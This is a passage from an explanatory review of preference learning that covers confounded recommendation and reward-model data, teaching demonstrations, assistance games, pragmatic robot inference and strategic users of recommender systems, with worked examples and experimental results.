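Schnabel and colleagues mention a friend's recommendation, which a music service would probably never record. The recommendation makes someone more likely to play a song, and a friend who knows their taste is also likely to suggest songs they will enjoy. The recommendation is then a confounder, an unseen factor that influences both a choice and its result.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of road and weather conditions. Drivers brake more on icy roads and also have more accidents there. If the record leaves out the ice, braking seems to cause accidents. This is a serious problem for preference inference because a learner that believed braking caused accidents, and assumed drivers believed it too, might conclude that drivers who braked wanted to crash.

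Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish what we learn by watching from what we learn by intervening. In an example adapted from theirs, doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else. A would cure the youngest 40 per cent of all patients, while B would cure only the youngest 30 per cent. In a record that omits age, nobody who received A recovered, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who received B. But 40 per cent of patients would recover if the doctors gave everyone A, and only 30 per cent if they gave everyone B. P(recovery | A) usually denotes the recovery rate among patients who got A, and P(recovery | do(A)) the rate if doctors assigned A regardless of the patient.

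Random assignment measures the second quantity directly, because a coin toss doesn't depend on a patient's age. Without random assignment, the learner needs other information. Liao and colleagues use instruments, which affect the choice but influence the result only through it, and proxies, which are recorded traces of the hidden cause. Windscreen wiper use, for instance, could be a proxy for rain. Their method also combines records from several places and prefers actions that do well under the least favourable estimates the data allow. It depends on causal assumptions that the records can't fully confirm.

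### The greedy casino

Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a casino whose owners exploit habits that gamblers don't know they have. The slot machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. A gambler arrives at one machine in a pair and can stay or switch to the other. Sober gamblers are drawn to the quiet machine and drunk ones to the blinking machine. Half the gamblers are drunk, and half arrive at a blinking machine. Cameras detect who is drunk, and the owners set the chances of winning accordingly.

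| Gambler | Machine they arrive at | Inclination | Chance of winning if they follow it | Chance of winning if they do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Quiet | Switch | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers observed on the casino floor win 15 per cent of the time, whether they stay or switch. The law requires a rate of 30 per cent, so inspectors test the machines by assigning players to them at random. These players win exactly 30 per cent of the time, again whether they stay or switch, and the casino passes. Standard learning programs that try both options do no better than choosing at random.

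A gambler can nevertheless win 45 per cent of the time by noticing which machine they are about to play and playing the other one. This triples their chances, and they don't need to know about the cameras or the effect of drink. Someone inclined to stay is either sober at a quiet machine or drunk at a blinking one, and in both cases the other machine pays better. The inclination is useful evidence because the hidden factors produced it.

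The inspectors' result doesn't show this because it is an average over two groups. Half of their players got the machine they would have chosen and won 15 per cent of the time, while the other half got the other machine and won 45 per cent of the time. To separate the groups, the inspectors would have had to ask each player which machine they intended to play before assigning one. Bareinboim and colleagues call this counterfactual randomisation. They prove that the best strategy that uses a person's inclination does at least as well as the best one that ignores it. The two do equally well if no hidden factor affects both the choice and the result.

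The casino's owners chose the payouts to punish players' instincts, so the example doesn't show that people should generally act against theirs. A doctor's gut feeling about a patient may reflect something real that isn't in the notes, and a machine that overrides the doctor without asking would then lose that information.

The casino example also shows how confounding can lead to wrong inferences about what people want. A learner that knew all the payouts would see sober gamblers always choose a 10 per cent chance of winning over a 50 per cent chance. If it assumed that the gamblers knew the odds too, it would have to conclude that they preferred to lose.

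### Prompts that users write themselves

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, which scores answers, on comparisons that people make during ordinary use. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that the user who picks the better answer also chose the topic by writing the prompt, and that the same hidden traits may influence both choices. Medical experts, for example, ask about obscure conditions, get answers full of jargon and tend to prefer the detailed ones. If the record doesn't show who is an expert, the reward model may learn to favor jargon for everyone who asks about such conditions, including frightened patients.

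Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which a reward model can correctly predict what people would choose between answers they haven't seen:

- *Consistency.* The recorded choice is the one the person would make whenever they faced that prompt and those two answers.
- *No hidden confounders.* Nothing outside the record influences both which texts a person sees and which they would prefer.
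- *Positivity.* Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring.

The third condition is unrealistic for whole texts because hardly any prompt occurs twice. The researchers therefore assume that a limited number of features, such as topic, length and accuracy, determine how much people like an answer, and require only that every combination of features can occur. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and records from several settings can sometimes make up for a condition that fails.

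Their first experiment tests what happens when some combinations of features are rare. A simulated rater judged answers by two features, giving a weight of one quarter to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. When the two features were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model correctly predicted 64.5 per cent of choices on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With a correlation of 0.9, this fell to 57.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the decline. The two features had a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset from which they took the answers.

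The second experiment uses a dataset in which raters had different aims. Some judged how helpful a chatbot was and mostly asked it for assistance, while others judged how harmless it was and tried to provoke it into bad behaviour. Other researchers had added artificial judgements of each group's conversations by the other group's standard, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often a prompt matched the rater's aim.

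They compared two reward models. The simpler one received the rater's aim as an extra input. The more elaborate one described each text in a way that was meant to give no clue to the rater's aim, then scored that description separately for each aim. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Training prompts that matched the rater's aim | Simple model, matched prompts | Simple model, mismatched prompts | Elaborate model, matched prompts | Elaborate model, mismatched prompts |
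|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.1 | 54.9 | 68.4 | 53.5 |
| 90% | 64.2 | 55.9 | 68.4 | 58.9 |
| 80% | 63.7 | 56.7 | 67.9 | 61.3 |
| 50% | 60.9 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 63.7 |

When every training prompt matched the rater's aim, neither model did much better than guessing on mismatched prompts, and the elaborate one did slightly worse. The elaborate design helped only when the training data included some mismatched prompts. A 20 per cent share was enough to give the elaborate model about three quarters of the improvement it got from a 50 per cent share. Its accuracy on matched prompts fell by about two points at most.

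These results probably understate the difficulty of using real records, because both models were given each rater's aim, which a chatbot company usually doesn't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's gold standard is a controlled experiment that assigns prompts and answers at random to a representative group of people. They also want developers to generate pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, and to ask raters for their reasons.

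Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a method that learns from people's reasons as well as their choices. In their example, a person always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The robot can't tell whether size or colour matters, so when the colours are swapped it may reach for the small box. The reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that size matters. The method converts the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal description of behaviour, and trains the model to explain the choice mainly by differences along that direction. In tests where such features no longer occurred together in the same way, the method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the methods it was compared with. But a stated reason helps only if it is the real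 one. The gamblers in the casino could not have mentioned the blinking lights, because they didn't know that the lights affected them.

### What random assignment loses

Controlled experiments have drawbacks too. Listeners have to sit through songs they dislike, and a rater may have to judge answers to a medical question they neither understand nor care about. Random assignment also discards the information in what people seek out.

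In the example of the 100 songs, suppose the learner knows the user's recording probabilities. Fifty self-selected ratings then also give evidence about the 50 unrated songs, each of which has an 80 per cent chance of being bad. If a researcher instead assigns 50 songs at random and gets a rating for each, the chance for every other song stays at 50 per cent. Inverse weighting wastes the evidence from missing ratings because it uses only the recorded ones, whereas Marlin and colleagues' model uses both. On LaunchCast, though, a missing rating was weak evidence, since most songs had none whether or not the user would have liked them. The presence of a rating was much more informative, and even without its value, it multiplied the odds that the user would give the song a five rather than a one by about 16.

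What people ask a chatbot about is similarly good evidence of what matters to them, and a developer who hands out the prompts will never see it. Which kind of record is better therefore depends on what the learner is trying to find out. Free choices are more useful for predicting what someone will look for next, and random assignment is more useful for finding out how they would like something they didn't look for. (Neither can remove the ambiguity that remains when several reward functions predict the same behaviour.)

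The random part can be small. Marlin and colleagues estimated their recording probabilities from 4,000 random ratings, and Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700. A music service could play a random song only occasionally. If it first asked what the user wanted to hear, as the casino inspectors should have done, it would also record the choice that the random song replaced.

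## Actions performed to show the learner what is wanted

A person who takes an apple to show a watching friend what they like has the same options as someone alone, and may choose just as freely. But for the person being watched, the value of taking the apple depends partly on what the friend will learn.

Ho and colleagues distinguish between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. A cook making chicken washes their hands after touching the raw meat. When teaching a beginner, the cook also makes sure the beginner sees the washing, because it signals that raw chicken mustn't touch the other food. IRL normally assumes that people are only doing the task, not showing it.

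### A model of showing

Ho and colleagues start with a literal demonstrator, someone who is just doing the task. As in Ramachandran and Amir's method, the noisy-choice formula gives the probability of each action, and multiplying these gives P_doing(j | R), the probability of a whole path j under the reward function R. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is literal then uses Bayes' rule to compute P_observing(R | j), the probability of each reward function given the path.

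A teaching demonstrator anticipates this inference and favours paths that lead the observer to the right reward function:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α,

where the sum runs over all the paths j′ that the person might take. The number α measures how reliably the person picks the more informative path. Suppose there are two paths, and the observer would give the right reward function a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.6 after the other. With α = 1 the teacher takes the clearer path 60 per cent of the time, and with α = 5 about 88 per cent of the time.

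A good example has to fit what is being taught and rule out the alternatives. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 both contain only even numbers, and they are equally likely if someone draws three even numbers at random with replacement. But a beginner who sees the first set may conclude that "even number" means the number 2. A program can compute which examples teach best, but Ho and colleagues wanted to know whether people choose such examples unprompted.

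### How people teach on a grid

In their first experiment, 60 online participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half knew where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The other half had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Going right first fits both goals, so the model predicts that someone showing the upper goal will go up first.

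People who were showing took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. They did this even though reaching the goal would reveal its location anyway. They also swerved more often when heading to the lower right corner (0.83 times against 0.26), which the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerve made the final approach look more deliberate.

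The second experiment was about preferences that carry over to new situations. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow goal tile was worth 10 points. Another 60 people took part, all of whom knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. Half also knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

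People who were only doing the task walked efficiently to the goal. Those who were demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked in loops. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A loop over orange tiles is informative because each extra visit would lose 2 points if orange were dangerous, so each visit makes that hypothesis less plausible to an observer. Steps on safe tiles lost no points, and the two groups won about the same number. Repetition does take time, though, which a demonstrator may not have outside the experiment, such as when cooking for hungry guests.

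Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It recovered the tiles' values better from the paths of people who were showing than from the paths of people who were just doing the task. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the 464 recorded paths to new participants, each of whom watched one and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high for showing paths as for doing paths.

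The original formula has an obvious gap, because the demonstrator's own reward doesn't appear in it. A teacher who followed it literally would walk over any number of dangerous tiles if doing so were informative enough. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, therefore had the demonstrator maximise a combined reward at each step,

r′ = r + κ × (b_after − b_before),

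where r is the ordinary reward, b is the probability that a literal observer gives to the true reward function before or after the step, and κ measures how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. If κ is zero, the person is only doing the task. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the extra terms add up to κ times the total rise in the observer's belief. This model explained the behaviour of people who were showing significantly better than a model of doing for seven of the eight reward functions. For people who were only doing the task, it did so for one of the eight.

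### A shared reward that only the person knows

In these experiments the person acts and the observer only watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let both of them act, in a game they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Later papers mostly call it an assistance game. It has states and a transition rule, like any Markov decision process, but two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward,

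r(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over its possible values and updates it as the human acts.

The game gives no separate reward for teaching or learning. The human teaches when a better-informed robot will bring more reward to both of them, and the robot learns from the human for the same reason. A person whose aims differ from the learner's has other reasons to influence the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example about office supplies to prove that the best way to do a task for oneself is not always the best way to teach it.

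A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Someone who thought only about their own turn would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes people act this way makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips, and 50 of each after seeing one of each. If θ is 0.49 and the person makes two staples, those are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of about 46.9. If the person instead makes one of each, those are worth 1 and the robot's 50 of each are worth 50, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains about 4 overall.

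Making one of each always leads to a total of 51, while making two paperclips leads to 92θ and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that still assumes the person is an expert considering only their own turn will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. If θ is actually 0.49, this belief is false, but it leads the robot to the right action.

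Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL to learn which areas of a grid were valuable. A person who simply did the task went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. A person who took the robot's inference into account also visited another good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the second kind of demonstration gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and led it to act better. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the person's choices were moderately reliable. It can't learn from moves it assumes are random, and if it assumes perfect choices, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path.

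The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path. Real users seldom know this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the best joint strategy requires coordination that nobody can program into a person. They leave open how a person and a robot would come to understand each other without agreeing on a strategy in advance.

### From small grids to Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that earlier studies tested assistance games only on small grids, with around ten or fewer possible reward functions and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. They built a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees a blueprint of a house and starts building, while an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. Each correct change to the blocks earns 1 point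 and each wrong one loses 1. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with ten block types, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

A common reinforcement learning method failed at this game. Early in training, the assistant placed most of its blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' program, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding how to help. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions before it chooses one.

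The program also needs a model of the person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human assistant, and compared eight models. The two that only pursued the reward, one of which approximated the noisy-choice model, predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best model for training an assistant was a hybrid that started from imitation and planned ahead.

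With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the human assistants built about 3 per cent. When real people built the same house with each assistant, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

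The assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. The person may not have been trying to teach, since somebody tidying up would also have broken that block. The experiment did not compare people who were trying to teach with people who were just building, so it can't show how much the assistant gained from teaching.

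There are also mathematical limits on how well such a pair can learn to cooperate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many rounds in which the person's preference may change each time. The assistant sees the person's action, responds, and then learns how much reward they both received. The person's action has to be useful in itself and signal what they want, but the most useful action may not be the best signal.

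A strategy for the person assigns an action to each preference, and a strategy for the assistant assigns a response to each of the person's actions. With only ten preferences and four actions for each player, there are 4¹⁴ pairs of strategies, or about 268 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In the long run, the two players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. This limit applies to the hardest games, so a program could still do better in a particular one. The computing time can grow with the number of possible preferences, so the guarantee is of little direct use in a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

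### Should a learner assume that people are teaching it?

When a friend says they ate some of the pizza, we infer that some is left. The sentence would also be true if they had eaten it all, but then they would have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic, and Ho and colleagues apply the idea to actions. A literal learner assumes that the person is just doing the task, whereas a pragmatic learner assumes that the person is teaching, so it considers why they didn't do something else.

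Milli and Dragan compare the two with an example about a lawn. A robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It starts at even odds and watches a person walk to a goal. If grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator is equally likely to take either route. If it isn't, they take the pavement. The person takes the pavement, so the literal robot calculates

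P(grass allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

A demonstrator who is teaching always walks on the grass if it is allowed, because only walking on it shows that it is allowed. If the demonstrator takes the pavement instead, a pragmatic robot therefore concludes that the probability of grass being allowed is 0.

Either robot can be wrong about the person. If the person is teaching and the robot is literal, its conclusion is too weak, but more demonstrations strengthen it. A second walk on the pavement lowers the probability that the person is happy with grass to 1/5, and a third lowers it to 1/9. If the person is just walking and the robot is pragmatic, half of the people who are happy with grass will convince it that grass is forbidden. More walks on the pavement won't correct this, since a probability of 0 stays at 0.

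We can compare the robots' errors by squaring the difference between the probability each robot assigns to grass being allowed and the truth, which is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if it isn't. The table gives the average over both possibilities.

| Person | Robot | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.06 |
| Just walking | Literal | 0.17 |
| Just walking | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

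A robot that never watched anyone and always gave even odds would also score 0.25. When the person is just walking, the pragmatic robot's wrong conclusions worsen its score as much as its right ones improve it.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings have this order in every game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. Let U(H, R) be the payoff when person H meets robot R. H₀ is the literal person, and R₀ is the robot that does best with H₀. H₁ is the teaching person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would, and R₁ is the robot that does best with H₁. Then:

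- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because no robot does better with H₁ than R₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching R₀ works at least as well as ignoring it.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because no robot does better with H₀ than R₀.

The proof assumes only that teaching does no harm with a literal robot, not that people teach perfectly. It shows that the best and worst possible outcomes both occur with a pragmatic robot, while the outcomes with a literal robot always fall in between. It doesn't establish which robot is better on average, because that depends on what share of people teach. In the lawn example, the pragmatic robot has the lower average error if more than 60 per cent of people are teaching.

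### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the recorded paths over coloured tiles, using the 2018 model of a teacher who balances points against the observer's belief. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions a person had in mind. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people just doing the task than the literal robot did with people asked to teach.

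The theory also predicts that the pragmatic robot will do best with people who are teaching. But the literal robot was slightly more accurate even with them, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better when simulated people followed the teaching model exactly, so the result with real people must be due to differences between the model and how they teach.

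One possibility is that some people who were asked to teach didn't. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70 per cent of them, while the literal model was the better fit for about 90 per cent of the people who were just doing the task. In a simulation where only 70 per cent of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed, but the pragmatic robot was still more accurate. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, which they could not identify, and that these reduce the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

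Human observers coped better with the idea that someone was teaching them. In the experiment with new observers, Ho and colleagues told half of the participants that the person on the grid was trying to show them which colours were safe. This raised their odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.14, a small but statistically significant effect. However, the benefit did not clearly differ between paths made by people who were showing and paths made by people who were only doing the task. If the observers had improved because they were reasoning about a teacher, the instruction should have helped less, or done harm, when there was no teacher. It may instead have made them watch more closely.

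A learner can also treat the person's intention as unknown and infer it from the path. Ho and colleagues simulated such an observer, which assigned a higher probability to an intention to inform when the paths came from people who were showing. In the lawn example, a robot that assumes 70 per cent of people teach would give grass a probability of about 0.13 after seeing the pavement route, instead of 1/3 or 0. Because this probability isn't 0, later evidence could still raise it.

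Milli and Dragan similarly gave the pragmatic robot a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. At each step, the simulated person acted like a teacher with some probability and like a literal demonstrator otherwise. A half-and-half mixture fitted the behaviour of people asked to teach far better than either pure model did. Adding even 1 per cent of the other kind of behaviour to a pure model greatly improved the fit, presumably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the moves people made. Yet the robot inferred people's reward functions no more accurately with the mixed model.

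### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

A learner infers a preference by comparing how probable the same action is under different reward functions. A model can become much better at predicting behaviour by capturing details that are the same under every reward function, such as how often people dawdle, but those details cancel out in Bayes' rule. A model can also predict better overall while becoming less accurate on one of the comparisons the inference depends on.

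Milli and Dragan use an example of nine observations, restated here with fruit, to prove that this can happen. Three people like apples best, and six like pears best. Two of the apple lovers take an apple and one takes a plum. Four of the pear lovers take a pear and two take a plum. Model 1 gives everyone a one-third chance of taking a plum and a two-thirds chance of taking their favourite, which matches the observed frequencies exactly. Model 2 is the same for apple lovers but gives pear lovers a two-thirds chance of taking a plum. Model 1 makes the nine choices four times as probable as Model 2 does.

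A learner that starts at even odds can then infer each person's favourite from the fruit they took. Under either model, taking an apple or a pear identifies the favourite with certainty. After a plum, Model 1 leaves the odds even, while Model 2 gives 2 to 1 in favour of pears. Model 2's inferences are better because two of the three people who took plums prefer pears. Model 2 gives the nine true favourites a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for Model 1.

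Model 2 does better here because its mistake cancels another one. The learner started at even odds, although pear lovers were twice as common as apple lovers. If it had started at 2 to 1 in favour of pears, Model 1 would have done better (0.148 against 0.128). The example is therefore a poor reason to prefer inaccurate models of people. But it shows that a test of how well a learner predicts behaviour can pick the wrong model, so it is better to test whether the learner recovers known preferences. The grid experiment allowed such a test because the experimenters had assigned the reward functions themselves.

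### The case for expecting a teacher

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pragmatic robot with a different argument. Their argument is less about the robot's average accuracy than about whether a person can get it to do what they want.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already standing on top of each other, and two are left to place. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The low shape needs the next block at the side. The person places a block at the side. If b was the robot's initial probability for the low shape, and the robot assumes that the person always acts optimally but isn't teaching, its new probability is

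2b / (1 + b).

This is the same calculation as on the lawn, where walking on the pavement is the only option if grass is forbidden and one of two if it is allowed. With b = ½, the formula gives 2/3 for the low shape, as the literal robot gave 2/3 to grass being forbidden. But with b = 0.2, the result is only 1/3, so the robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side. Both moves produce the tall shape, so someone who wants the low one can't get it. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help.

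A teacher can break the deadlock through where they place the block. Someone who wants the tall shape does slightly better by putting the block on top, because this makes the goal clear even to a literal robot. If people reliably do this, a block at the side can only mean that they want the low shape, and a pragmatic robot that knows this will build the low shape whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, a robot that reasons this way identifies the goal in one step and plays the best possible strategy for the whole game. They also argue that such a robot is more responsive to people even when its model of them is inaccurate.

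The argument is convincing about control, but a more responsive robot can make more mistakes if people don't know how it interprets them. Suppose 80 per cent of people want the tall shape and nobody is teaching. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. Half of those who want the tall shape will happen to put their block at the side, and the pragmatic robot will build the wrong shape for them, so it is right only 60 per cent of the time. If everyone teaches, the pragmatic robot is always right, while the literal robot still fails the 20 per cent who want the low shape. On average, the pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal one if more than half of people teach.

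Which robot is better thus depends on whether users can learn its conventions. Someone who uses the same robot every day may soon discover that a block at the side means the low shape, and can then build either shape at will. A user of the literal robot can't gain this ability, however much they practice. A passer-by whom the robot observes only once can't learn the convention, so a literal interpretation is safer for them. When both teacher and learner are programs, a designer can make them suit each other. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) describes artificial teachers that earn an extra reward for demonstrations from which they could correctly infer their own goal. For human teachers, Milli and Dragan instead suggest building simpler robots that are easier to teach.

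### What the grids leave out

The finding that standard IRL learns better from showing depends partly on what the learner knew in advance. Ho and colleagues didn't let the algorithm give any coloured tile a positive value, so when people walked in loops over orange tiles to show that orange was safe, it could only conclude that orange was not bad. A learner that could give orange a positive value might have taken the loops as evidence that people love orange tiles. Outside a grid, a learner seldom knows that an option is at best harmless, so a beginner who watches a cook wash their hands three times could conclude that the cook likes washing.

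The people in these experiments also didn't have to work out what they wanted. The experimenters told them which colours were safe, and the Minecraft players had a blueprint in front of them. The results show that people can communicate a goal they already know exactly. Someone planning their own house may not know how high they want the walls until they see them, in which case they can't demonstrate that preference beforehand.

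## Actions performed to influence what the learner does

The people who walked in loops over orange tiles wanted the person watching to believe something true, that orange was safe. Other people care only about what the learner will do next. A guest who finds pears dull and wants apples at the next party may tell the host that they hate pears. Such strategic behaviour is still evidence about preferences, but a learner that takes it literally will misjudge them.

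A person may take the same action to inform a learner as to steer it. In the game with paperclips and staples, the person left the robot with a slightly false belief, but this did no harm because both players wanted the same outcome. A loan applicant, by contrast, may want the bank's approval whether or not they can repay. Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for the study of people who change their behaviour or their data to get a favourable decision. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) lists lending, insurance, hiring and university admission among the areas where it matters. The interests of a music or video service and its users may overlap only in part. Both want good recommendations, but the service may also want to keep users watching or listening, and users have only a few buttons for expressing what they like.

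### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, compare two kinds of user. At each step t, a service recommends an item z_t, the user responds with some behaviour b_t, such as watching, skipping or clicking "like", and the user receives a value U(z_t, b_t). A naive user picks the response with the highest immediate value. A strategic user picks a way of responding that maximises the expected total over all T recommendations,

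E[U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T)],

knowing that later items depend on earlier responses. If T is 1, the two users behave identically. The expectation uses the user's own belief about how the service chooses items, which may be wrong.

Suppose a user gets a value of 1 from watching a cat video, 0 from skipping one and 3 from a typical video about something else. They believe that if they watch the cat video, the next ten recommendations will all be cat videos, and that if they skip it, none will be. A naive user watches, because 1 is more than 0. A strategic user compares 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 for watching with 0 + 10 × 3 = 30 for skipping, and skips a video they would have enjoyed. Watching gains 1 now but loses 20 later if the ten cat videos follow, so skipping is worthwhile if the user puts the chance of that above 5 per cent.

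If the same user thought the service used only likes, they would watch the video without clicking "like" and expect a total of 31. Two people with the same tastes can therefore leave different records because they have different beliefs about the service.

A learner that ignores this will be much too confident. Suppose β is 2 and the learner considers two hypotheses, that a cat video is worth 1 to the user or −1. If all users are naive, one skip multiplies the odds that the user dislikes cat videos by 7.4. If half of all users are strategic and skip cat videos whether or not they like them, the same skip multiplies the odds by only about 1.7. Five skips in a row should multiply the odds by even less in total, about 1.5, because a user who skips that consistently is probably strategic. A learner that assumes everyone is naive would multiply them by about 22,000.

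The user in this example loses little as long as the service stays the same, since they get the other videos they prefer. If the service changed so that watching one cat video no longer led to many more, the user would be happy to watch one occasionally, but their old record would wrongly suggest that they dislike cat videos.

### An experiment with a music player

Strategic behaviour is hard to detect on a real service because nobody else knows what the user truly enjoys or what they believe about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues tested for it indirectly by varying what people believed about how the algorithm works and whether any recommendations would follow, since neither should affect a naive user's behaviour.

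The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant spent two five-minute sessions with a music player that had buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. The songs came up at random, so nothing participants did could influence which songs were played.

The researchers told half of the participants that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and the other half that it was about what music people in general like. In the first session, they told everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to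 each song. A third group received no such information.

The group that thought likes mattered gave a like or dislike to 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group that thought listening time mattered. The ratio is about 1.8, although Cen and colleagues give it as 1.9 in their summary. The group given no information fell between the two, about three songs from each, which suggests that people already assume music services use likes.

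The promise of recommendations also changed how people behaved. Those who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these people were sifting through the songs to train the algorithm instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed.

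Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the algorithm had more effect on participants who expected recommendations than on those who didn't. This fits the strategic model poorly, because the information should matter mainly to people who expect something from the algorithm. They suggest that participants relied on habits from real services. Another possible explanation is that people with nothing to gain were trying to be helpful.

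Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants do what they think the experimenter wants. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation. Their best evidence is the promise of recommendations, because each participant saw only one description of the study, and it did not name any action that the researchers hoped to see. Yet the promise increased even the clicks on controls that no instruction mentioned. (Someone who is testing a music-discovery algorithm might still feel that they ought to give it plenty to work with.)

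Cen and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. People who were told that listening time mattered used likes less, even though their instructions did not mention likes. But a participant who wanted to oblige the researchers could easily have worked out that likes no longer counted. People who were told about likes varied their listening time less, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Finally, participants under 35 responded to the promise mostly by skipping and older ones mostly by liking, but compliance might also differ with age. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a somewhat reassuring test with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results.

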